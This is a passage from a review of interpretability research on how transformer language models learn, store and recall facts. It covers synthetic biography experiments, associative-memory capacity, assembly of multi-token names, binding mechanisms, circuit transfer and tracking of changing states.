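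They trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on everyone's biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

The results depended on how the biographies varied:

| Training text for each person | Accuracy on test questions |
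|---|---|
| one biography, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| one biography, in a random order | 4.4% |
| the same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| five differently worded biographies, in the standard order | 41% |
| five differently worded biographies, in random orders | 96.6% |

The model in the first row memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. It also learned the questions in its training set, but could answer few new ones. More than half of its correct answers to new questions were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. A network more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, did no better.

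To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to predict all six attributes from the activation just before each one. With one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With five varied and shuffled biographies, accuracy was nearly 100% before the text had given any attribute.

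The first model had evidently learned to predict the employer from the earlier facts in the biography. That works well when the facts always come in the same order. There are 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, so a date narrows the choice to a few people, and a date with a birth city almost always identifies one. The model can then predict the employer without using the name, but a question supplies only the name, so the model can't answer it this way. Shuffling and rewording make the other facts less reliable as cues, which leaves the name as the best one.

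### Asking questions during training or afterwards

Mixing questions into the original training can also help a model recall facts, even without varied text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in the questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied why this works. They fine-tuned versions of Llama, Pythia and Qwen with about three or four billion parameters on 10,000 invented people. Each person had one biography of six sentences in a fixed order. Two-stage training presented all the biographies first, then the questions about 5,000 of the people. Mixed training presented both in random order.

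On questions about the other 5,000 people, mixed training gave an accuracy more than 38 points higher than two-stage training. Models from both schedules had stored the biographies with at least 88.7% accuracy and answered at least 98.1% of their training questions correctly, so failure to learn the training data doesn't explain the gap. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, since the mixed Llama model was trained on about 338,000 examples (updates multiplied by batch size) and the two-stage one on about 321,000.

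Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training gives a fact the same internal form in a biography and in a question. For each person, they compared the model's activations just before it produced the person's job in the two formats. In Llama, the activations were similar enough to pass a threshold for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. Recall usually failed for people below the threshold.

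This comparison is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity within a small set of directions, chosen by a procedure that favoured directions separating successful from failed recall. Some of the link between similarity and success therefore results from how the directions were chosen.

Another of their tests doesn't have this problem. They trained one probe to predict the job from a sentence containing only the name and the relation, and another to predict it from the full biography. The first probe reached 81.6% of the second's accuracy after mixed training, but only 47.8% after two-stage training. This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, since the two-stage model again depends on parts of the biography that a question leaves out.

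The order of training therefore matters most when the text is repetitive. Allen-Zhu and Li's two-stage model did better with five varied biographies per person than their mixed model did with only one.

### The plateau before the first facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked the learning process. They rewrote the biographies to measure recall without asking questions. Every sentence gives the full name and makes the attribute's type clear before stating its value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", so predicting "Shanghai" tests recall. Each attribute has 25 templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so the model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

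They compared the model's loss with that of an ideal model that knows every list of possible values but nothing about any individual:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \ln n_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of possible values of attribute $k$, such as 200 universities or 800 birthplaces. With these lists of values, $L_0$ is about 6.8. A model with a loss below this must have stored some information about particular people.

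The study's main model, a transformer with 44 million parameters, learned in three phases. It quickly learned which values are possible for each attribute, and its loss reached $L_0$. The loss then stayed there, sometimes for a large part of training, before the model began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

To find out what happens during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model at different stages of training. They then trained a new model from scratch but made it use the saved model's attention weights. The new model had no plateau when those weights were saved after the first model's plateau. During the plateau, then, the model is apparently still learning to attend to the name.

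They attribute this to how training corrects errors. When the model predicts the wrong birthplace, the correction reaches the positions that attention drew on. If attention is spread over irrelevant words, little of the correction reaches the name, so the link between name and birthplace strengthens slowly. Attention weights from very early in training were even worse than untrained ones, probably because the model was attending to the words that indicate the type of attribute at that stage.

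If this explanation is right, seeing a few people often should shorten the plateau, because the model can learn from them where to look and use the same attention for everyone else. It did, unless the imbalance was too great. But the rarer people then took longer to learn. The best schedule started with a subset of people and later switched to the whole population. This may partly explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, improved recall for people with only one biography.

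As soon as the model could recall facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident false predictions about unfamiliar people, though with less confidence than for people it had been trained on. Fine-tuning on new people then erased many of the facts it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Including some of the old biographies in the fine-tuning data only partly prevented this loss.

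The attention weights stayed stable during this collapse, so the damage was probably in the MLPs. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in a small MLP without attention. Most of their experiments beyond the basic three phases used a single run per setting, but the phases appeared across many model sizes and settings.

### Does variety matter when a name is one token?

In English biographies, a model must assemble names from several tokens, and a fact can be phrased in many ways, so it isn't obvious which of these makes variety in the training text necessary. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) removed both in *Facts in Stats*. Their facts are 100 pairs of single tokens. Each of their ten templates is a random process that generates filler, with two positions reserved for the pair. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training, then tested the fact in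 the remaining ones.

Varying the templates mattered even with single-token names, so the need for variety can't come only from names that span several tokens. When each fact appeared in very few templates, the model could fail to recall it in a new one however long it trained, depending on how the templates differed. More variety slowed the learning of facts in familiar templates, so an intermediate amount worked best when the training run was short.

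Behnia and colleagues traced the failure of recall to the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input and output. They took both sets of vectors from a model trained on varied data and retrained the remaining parts on data with little variety. The resulting model could recall facts in new templates, but replacing only one set was not enough.

### How many facts fit in a matrix

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2025) simplified the text further. Each input contains one subject token and one relation token, such as "France" and "capital", at random positions. Random noise tokens fill the other positions, and an end marker follows. The model must output "Paris". With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, it has to store $S \times R$ facts and learn to ignore the noise.

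Their explanation of the storage uses an associative memory, a matrix that turns the vector for an input into the vector for its answer. For simplicity, take one relation. Let $e_x$ be the vector for country $x$, $u_y$ the vector for capital $y$, and $f(x)$ the right capital. The matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} e_x^{\top}$$

The score of capital $y$ for country $x$ is then

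$$u_y^{\top} W e_x = \sum_{x'} (u_y \cdot u_{f(x')})(e_{x'} \cdot e_x)$$

Suppose there are three countries, whose vectors are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three capitals have vectors arranged in the same way. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. If the input is France, the stored facts contribute these amounts:

| Stored fact | Score for Paris | Score for Tokyo |
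|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 1 | −0.5 |
| Japan, Tokyo | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Kenya, Nairobi | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.75 |

Nairobi also gets −0.75, so Paris scores highest, and by symmetry the other two countries also give the right capitals. The matrix stores three facts with only four numbers and two-dimensional vectors. If the countries' vectors had to be at right angles, only two would fit in a plane.

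The same idea works for random vectors in $d$ dimensions. Two of them typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each unrelated fact adds about $1/d$ to a score, with a random sign. Together, $N$ facts add noise of about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The right answer scores about 1, so it remains the highest as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$, the number of entries in the matrix. The number of facts the matrix can store therefore grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

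"Roughly" leaves out some logarithmic factors. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), the proof for this simple sum requires $d^2$ to be much larger than $N(\log N)^4$. When Nichani and colleagues trained such matrices, they needed only about $N \log N$ parameters. For 10,000 facts, the logarithmic factors are about 7,200 and 9, so the proof requires far more parameters than the trained matrices needed.

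### Storage in attention or in the MLP

Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in their task if either its attention component or its MLP has roughly as many parameters as there are facts. In both cases, the attention component also has to be large enough to pick out the subject and relation from the noise.

If attention stores the facts, a head that attends to "France" promotes every answer connected with France and a head that attends to "capital" promotes every capital, so only "Paris" gets both contributions. Chughtai and colleagues found this kind of addition in Pythia. If the MLP stores the facts, attention only adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP turns their sum into "Paris".

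In experiments with eight possible answers per relation, the largest set of facts a model could memorise grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. No method could do much better than this, because a fact with eight equally likely answers contains three bits of information, so the parameters must hold at least about three bits per fact. Models could memorise a set of 1,024 facts with a smaller MLP if they had more attention parameters, or the reverse.

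These results matter for the dispute over whether Qwen stores facts in attention or in MLPs. Either component can store facts, so there is no theoretical reason to expect every model to store them in the same place.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses ordinary gradient training on a limited number of examples and finds that it reaches the same optimal capacity under certain conditions.

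Nichani and colleagues also studied how the loss changes during training, using a simplified form of attention. With 16 subjects, four relations and eight answers per relation, the loss started near $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$ because the model gave all 32 answers equal probability. It then stayed near $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ before falling to zero. During this plateau, the model used the relation to narrow the answers to eight but ignored the subject, as if it answered a question about the capital of France with a random capital.

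They prove that this stage occurs when there are many more subjects than relations. Each relation then appears in far more examples than any one subject, so the model learns to use the relation first. Zucchet and colleagues note that this stage resembles the plateau they found. Since a plateau also appears with one-token subjects and random filler, it can't be a by-product of English sentences or long names.

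### Storing the facts in the subject's vector

Nichani and colleagues gave every token a random vector that stayed fixed. Language models learn these vectors in training, which allows another way to store facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that a subject's vector can itself contain all of its attributes:

$$s_x \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} B_r\, a_{g_r(x)}$$

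Here $g_r(x)$ is the attribute of subject $x$ for relation $r$, $a$ is that attribute's vector, and $B_r$ puts $a$ in the part of the subject's vector that belongs to relation $r$. The MLP then has to select one part, which it can do with units that output zero for any negative input. If the relation pushes every part except the requested one far below zero, only the requested attribute remains. The same MLP works for every subject because it contains no facts.

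They prove that the vectors need a number of dimensions proportional only to $R \log N$ for $N$ subjects. The MLP therefore needs fewer parameters, but there is one vector for each subject, so the table of vectors still grows with the number of facts, and the total number of parameters is similar to that in the earlier account.

One set of experiments used 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with random answers drawn from one pool that all relations share. A one-layer transformer that learned its subject vectors memorised all the facts with 128 dimensions. When the subject vectors were random and fixed, the transformer needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations.

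The strongest evidence that the MLP only selects comes from a transfer test. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts and calculated subject vectors that contain the new attributes in the same arrangement. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions with no further training, though it should have failed if it had stored the old facts.

They could also change one attribute in a subject's vector while leaving answers about its other attributes mostly unchanged. Huang and colleagues found this hard to do with a real city's country and language. It is easier with invented facts, which fits the idea that links between real attributes cause some of the difficulty.

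The model's mistakes also fit the account. When it had too few dimensions for 16 relations, 78% to 84% of its errors gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At about the same accuracy, the share was much lower in models with fixed vectors, 39% against 84%. The errors therefore help show which kind of storage a network uses.

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for similar structure in five language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the activation at a name's last token to the output vector for the answer's first token. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank among all tokens. Probes on the best layer scored 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. On facts from T-REx, a dataset of Wikipedia text aligned with a database,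 the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer.

So the activation at a real name contains many attributes that a linear map can read, as the theory predicts. But the signal was clearly weaker in the input vectors than in the middle and later layers, as subject enrichment would predict. The small model already has this structure in its input vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test whether the language models use an MLP to select among the attributes, so the evidence for that step comes only from the small networks.

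### Working out which attribute the examples ask for

In all of these tasks, the input includes the relation or clearly indicates it. But in the contextual recall task of Vasudeva and colleagues, the input contains only pairs, such as the Colosseum with Italy and Niagara Falls with Canada, followed by an unpaired name, such as the Parthenon.

The model recalled facts well when filler indicated the type of attribute but had almost zero accuracy on bare pairs. Fine-tuning it on bare pairs about half of the subjects taught it to answer for the other half too. Fine-tuning on sequences with one to five filler tokens also worked. That was too little filler to identify the type reliably, so the model had to use the examples.

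Differences in the original training text probably explain why this result differs from the first biography experiment, where training on questions about half of the people barely helped the model answer questions about the rest. Vasudeva and colleagues put each subject's attributes in a random order and generate new filler every time, so their text already has the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li found necessary.

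In the fine-tuned model, the activation at the end of the prompt came to represent the type of attribute. Prompts about the same type had similar activations, and more examples made the groups of activations more distinct. When the researchers shifted the activation from one type's average towards another's, the model's answers moved towards the second type.

They also worked out how this could happen in a simpler, attention-only network whose original training data marks each relation with a single token. One head reads the subject and lowers the score of every attribute that doesn't belong to it. Another reads the relation token and raises the score of every attribute of that type. Bare pairs have no relation token, so fine-tuning has to teach the second head to read the example answers instead, while the first head keeps its stored facts.

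This explains why half of the subjects can be enough. Fine-tuning needs to cover all the countries, so that the second head learns which answers belong together, but it can leave out some landmarks. Under certain assumptions, the researchers prove that one or two training steps on each of the relevant matrices are sufficient. Their proof requires every attribute value to appear in fine-tuning, so it gives no guarantee for a country missing from the examples.

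### What one-token subjects leave out

A one-token subject has its own vector, so a researcher can write the whole memory as a sum over facts and calculate its capacity. This isn't possible for the people in the biographies. Zucchet and colleagues draw first and middle names from a list of 900, so in a population of 64,000, each first name belongs to about 70 people, and the vector for "Frida" can't contain one person's birthplace. As in the athlete study, the model must first combine the parts of the name, a step the storage proofs don't cover.

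In Zucchet and colleagues' model, attention began to gather the parts of a name within a few hundred steps, so learning to do this did not cause the plateau. They caution that their text may make this unusually easy to learn, because gathering the name also helps the model predict which template comes next.

Nichani and colleagues' task also doesn't reveal the gap between memorising a text and being able to use it. Training and testing use the same format, and every sequence has new noise, so the model can't rely on the surrounding words. A perfect score shows that a network can store facts and find them among noise, but not that it could answer a question in a new form.

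A dataset with only one-token answers can also make a model look much more capable than it is. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models like BERT could not learn to extract attributes from the biographies, even with varied text, unless the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date.

Making facts random also removes the connections between attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their facts as the worst case for storage, because they contain no pattern a network could use to save space. Real facts have many such patterns, but these can also make recall harder. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the city of work depends entirely on the employer, and it was the attribute their models recalled worst. When the employer came first in the text, the model tended to link the city to the company instead of the person. Recalling the city from the person's name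 alone then takes two steps, while the other attributes take one.

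## Do the results hold for longer names and ordinary text?

Most names in ordinary text take more than one token. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found that 87% of the names in a standard test set took two or more. In ordinary text, names also recur, phrasing varies and things move. Researchers have tested some of the single-token findings under these conditions, mostly one condition at a time.

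### How a model puts a name together

Because information flows only forwards, a model can combine the pieces of a name such as "Star Wars" only at the name's last token or later, a step called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence for this step. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on two Llama models. Each probe took a single activation and predicted the token at that position or a nearby one. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it, while other tokens showed no such drop. The last tokens of multi-token words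 in Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern as the last tokens of names. Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure" and suggest that the model is replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole.

A failed probe shows only that the information is no longer in the form the probe was trained to detect. Morand and colleagues found that much of it remains in another form, at least in the Pythia and Phi models they tested. They took the activation at a name's last token, inserted it into a new run without the original text, and used a trained vector to prompt the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, but the best model reproduced 9% of random three-token sequences. How often a name appeared in training text mattered more than its number of tokens.

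When the model could also see the original text, Phi-2's score rose from 64% to 93%. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token doesn't generally store the entire name. This is convincing for the spelling, which a model can look up in the text. But the last token may still identify the person or place. The wrong answers were typically close in meaning to the right ones, and the test would count "New York City" as wrong if the text said "NYC".

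Some multi-token words may never become a single unit. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the last token could usually be decoded as the full word after three to five layers, though some words took up to 15. The decoding never succeeded for 23% of multi-token words.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out the steps by splitting single-token words. For example, they gave Llama2-7B "poor" as "po" and "or", then compared the activation at the second token with the activation for the intact word, both near the top of the network. A cosine similarity close to 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

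Busigin and Pinter then copied activations from well-rebuilt words into badly rebuilt ones and measured how much of the gap this closed. Some pairs, such as "poor" and "error", share their last piece, so the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. For these pairs, copying the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", copying that output closed 1%, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece to the last token, where the MLP combines it with the last piece.

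Longer words need a few more layers. The activation at the last token held enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. The middle pieces help by passing information along. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in 12 models, but the number of layers varied with how a model represents position. Models that use rotary encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens, took one to five layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten.

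How a word is split into tokens also affects the model's predictions. Llama2-7B treated "ad-vanced" much like "advanced", but after "advance-d" it predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word.

These experiments compare split words with their intact forms, so they can't include names that have no single-token form. Such names might be easier to assemble than the artificial splits because they appeared in the same pieces throughout training, or harder because many are rare. The two-step account probably describes how assembly begins in both cases, but the layer numbers for "poor" may not apply to "Liechtenstein".

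### Longer answers become readable later

Names are part of the input, while answers are part of the output, and length may affect them differently. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied answers of one, two and three tokens to factual questions, such as where the Statue of Liberty is. They used a "tuned lens", a trained linear map that converts an intermediate activation into a ranking of possible next tokens. For each correct answer, they recorded the earliest layer at which the right token ranked first. These are the approximate averages for two models with 32 layers each:

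| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the only token of a one-token answer | 15 | 20 |
| the first token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

The later tokens of a long answer became readable at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became readable on average at about layer 27, the second at about 20 and the third at about 12. Once "New York" is part of the input, the model needs little further computation to predict "City".

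Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is hard because the model also has to anticipate the rest of the answer. That is possible, but they compared different facts. One-token answers tend to be common words, and the facts behind them may be better known. A fairer test would compare equally familiar answers to the same kind of question, such as country names that the tokenizer keeps whole and country names that it splits.

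The lens could also introduce errors. Gupta and colleagues checked the fact results by stopping the model at earlier layers and reading its prediction, but they used the same lens to read it. For multiple-choice questions, they ran an independent check by copying activations from one task into another. The model's answers switched tasks at about the layers the lens had indicated.

### Which single-token findings does this threaten?

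Conclusions about timing are the most at risk of not holding for longer names and ordinary text. A researcher who finds that one-token answers are readable by layer 15 and looks for longer answers there may wrongly conclude that the model can't recall them. The delay is smaller for names, which the model usually assembles in a few early layers. Dai and colleagues found their entity and relation numbers most clearly in layers 10 to 20, so a typical name would be ready in time, but a word that takes 15 layers to assemble would be late. There is even less time before the pointer in the reflexive mechanism, which *Mixing Mechanisms* locates in layers 6 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, earlier than the other two signals.

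Conclusions about where a model stores information may also fail to hold for longer names, because information about a long name may be spread over its tokens and the ones after it. This happens even with short names. One experiment in *Mixing Mechanisms* blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to the word that the question asks about, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. When the next token was also blocked, accuracy fell to 8%. Blocking only the next token lowered accuracy by one point, so the model had stored a usable copy of the information there but normally didn't need it.

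A single position can also carry information about several entities, as Bogdan and Lindsey found for neighbouring characters. When they trained a separate classifier for each combination of token position and character, they could also read the first character's trait from later positions in the text.

Relying on single-token names is a much smaller problem for conclusions that don't depend on a particular layer or token. Zhou's vectors for moving from one fact to another worked for dishes with multi-token names. Elhelo and Geva's scores for attention heads, calculated from single-token words, usually predicted the heads' outputs for longer names too. These results support the view that a model uses many of the same mechanisms for short and long names once it has combined a name's tokens.

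To test this directly, researchers need a way to compare names of different lengths. The simplest way is to match their last tokens, but this ignores whatever the model stores elsewhere. Averaging over all of a name's tokens includes that information, and Morand and colleagues found that it helped models write out the name. But the average also includes the early tokens, which are less informative. For whole prompts, researchers can match tokens by their relative position within a section.

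In *From Tokens to Words*, researchers took a model's combined representation of a multi-token word and added it to the vocabulary as a new token. A long name could then occupy one position, so the usual patching methods would apply. However, this works only for words that the model does combine, and the model may process the new token differently from the original pieces. A researcher would still have to check that a finding holds for the name when it is split into its original tokens.

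### Long and reworded text

A finding may seem to fail on ordinary text because the model gets the facts wrong or because the probe misses facts that the model has recorded correctly. The explanation may also describe a mechanism that the model uses only for the original kind of prompt.

*Mixing Mechanisms* mostly tests the explanation that models recall facts through a mix of positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The researchers wrote 12 ways of stating each fact, such as "is stored in", "was left in" and "ended up in", and chose one at random for each group of words. The balance between the three mechanisms stayed the same in both models tested, which is good evidence that they don't depend on one repeated sentence.

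They also put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, using sentences such as "this is a known fact". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the pattern changed little even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, more answers followed position, and the positional signal became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

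The researchers suggest that this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents. It also limits their formula, because the weights would have to change with the length of the text. The explanation still identifies the right mechanisms, but it no longer predicts how much each one contributes.

They call this filler free-form text, but it is much easier than a real document because they chose sentences with no other people, pronouns or competing facts for the model to track. The experiment shows how distance affects binding. It doesn't test what happens when the text in between contains other information the model has to track.

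The propositional probes that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained on template sentences also recovered facts from the rewritten stories and the Spanish translations. This suggests that the probes had learned more than the template.

Their errors are hard to interpret, though, because the model often got facts from the translations wrong when Feng and colleagues asked it directly. If the model answers correctly but the probe misses the fact, the error is probably in the probe. If both miss it, someone has to check whether the translation still states the fact.

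### Real documents

Dai and colleagues tried their cell-based method, which predicts an entity number and a relation number from an attribute's activation, on Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with labelled facts. They numbered the facts in order of appearance. One document, for example, begins with the politician Bill Cole's date of birth, then gives his nationality, his party and the West Virginia Senate. When an attribute had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' activations.

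Dai and colleagues then compared the 50 test documents most similar to the training documents, the 50 least similar and 50 from the middle. The numbers were easier to predict in the more similar documents. They conclude that the signal can be found in real text when similar examples are available for training.

The experiment used a new regression fitted on documents from the same collection, so it doesn't show whether a regression trained on the invented stories would work on a real biography.

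The regression could also succeed on similar documents without using any information about binding. If most biographies begin with a date of birth, it can learn that dates are usually [1, 1]. Random assignment prevents this in the invented texts but not in real documents. A useful control would be to predict the numbers from the attribute's type alone (e.g. date or nationality).

The poor results on dissimilar documents are just as ambiguous. The regression may have been trained on too few examples of such text. The labels may not match the model's numbering, because the model might also number people and facts that a document mentions but the dataset doesn't list. Or the model may not use a grid of entities and relations in such documents. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how far their account applies to naturally occurring text.

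### Stereotypes

Another of their tests checks whether the model uses the facts in the prompt when they conflict with associations from training. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The text then says that the person living in Singapore is male and the person living in Canada is female. To find the CEO's gender, the model has to connect the two sentences about Canada rather than rely on the stereotype that CEOs are men.

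Dai and colleagues tested their regression on Tulu-2-13B. From the activation at a word such as "female", it had to predict which of the two people the word described, so chance is 50%. They compared its accuracy with figures they estimated from charts in the paper by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt:

| Method | Facts fit the stereotype | Facts contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
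| propositional probes | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| cell-based regression | 0.95 | 0.94 |

When the facts contradicted the stereotype, the model answered little better than chance, yet the regression could still identify the right person from its activations. The model therefore seems to have recorded the facts correctly but failed to use them in its answer. Its stored association between CEOs and men probably interfered, although the probe results alone can't show this.

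The result provides little evidence about ordinary text, because the training and test texts used the same template with different words. The test also used only the entity number. The result supports the claim that the model binds a gender to a person, but has little bearing on the grid of entities and relations.

### Does a new template need a new explanation?

A probe may keep working when the prompt changes even though the model has started to use different components. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for such changes by comparing circuits. To them, a circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that reproduces the model's behaviour when the researcher replaces all other activations with ones from an altered prompt. They measure its faithfulness as

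$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than $\varnothing$.

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. The table counts the pairs of variants for which the circuits worked in both directions, one direction or neither:

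| Task | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| choosing between two people's names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| all tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. A circuit found with one template is therefore a poor guide to how the model does other versions of the task.

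However, the totals don't measure the effect of wording alone. Eight of the 17 binding variants differ in which item the question asks about, from the first in the prompt to the eighth. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The three binding pairs that failed in both directions all come from this group. So the strongest evidence that binding uses different mechanisms comes from changing the item's position in the list rather than from rephrasing, in line with *Mixing Mechanisms*.

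One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The circuit for a complex prompt may include everything a simpler prompt needs, in which case the model has one mechanism and uses only part of it for the simpler prompt. Two circuits may also differ because the search kept only the top 5% of connections and dropped some that mattered slightly less. Rai and colleagues allowed for sampling noise in the scores, but a transfer can still fail because of flaws in the method for finding circuits.

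A circuit can also have high faithfulness when it combines more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, at least as high as circuits found for each task separately. Those separate circuits barely worked on the other task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, which could not be seen from that circuit's scores.

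To fix this, they group the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. This separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits did not have consistently clearer structure than circuits from random groups, so the method detects large differences better than subtle ones.

### Facts that change within a text

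In nearly all of the experiments so far, a fact stays true throughout the prompt. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts in which facts change. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model has to complete a sentence about what one box contains.

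Tang and colleagues found no sign that CodeLlama-13B updates a picture of the boxes after each instruction, as a person might. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. Probes trained to predict which box each object was in stayed below 30%, where chance was about 12%. The model seems to collect information about one box when the question specifies that box.

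The model also doesn't seem to work through the instructions in order at that point. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but Tang and colleagues didn't find this. These negative results come from linear probes, so the model could still store a full picture in a form that the probes can't read, although several kinds of probe gave the same result.

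The account of fixed facts partly applies when objects are added or removed. The model uses the same directions to represent the order of objects added later as it does for objects in the original description, although many of the attention heads involved are different. Removing an object requires a different mechanism, because the text still contains the sentence that puts the jar in Box 2.

CodeLlama-13B appears to mark a removed object with a tag that makes the model less likely to give it as an answer. Probes could read whether an object had been removed from a particular box, both at the object's name and, more accurately, at the box number. Tang and colleagues then erased this information from one token at a time. The object returned to the answer when they erased the information at its name, but not when they erased it at the box number. The model therefore apparently doesn't use the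 information at the box number, even though probes read it more accurately there.

As a result, the model treats "Remove the jar from Box 2" almost as if it meant "there is no jar". In the original dataset, this always gives the right answer, because each object appears in only one box. A rule that researchers use to keep answers unambiguous had hidden a flaw in the mechanism. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

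| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The explanation predicted errors that nobody had looked for, which is strong evidence in its favour. The two pills are the clearest case. The hat is less clear, because a reader could take the impossible instruction as a slip and assume the writer wanted the hat gone. The larger model scored almost perfectly on the peach, so it can take the order of events into account at least some of the time, and a global tag can't be its whole mechanism.

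Erasing the tag repaired many of the errors. At the best layer, it restored the hat in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and the pill in 73%, with similar figures for Llama-3.1-70B. It restored the peach in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures. That case depends on the peach going into Box 0 after it left Box 1, and erasing a tag doesn't supply that order.
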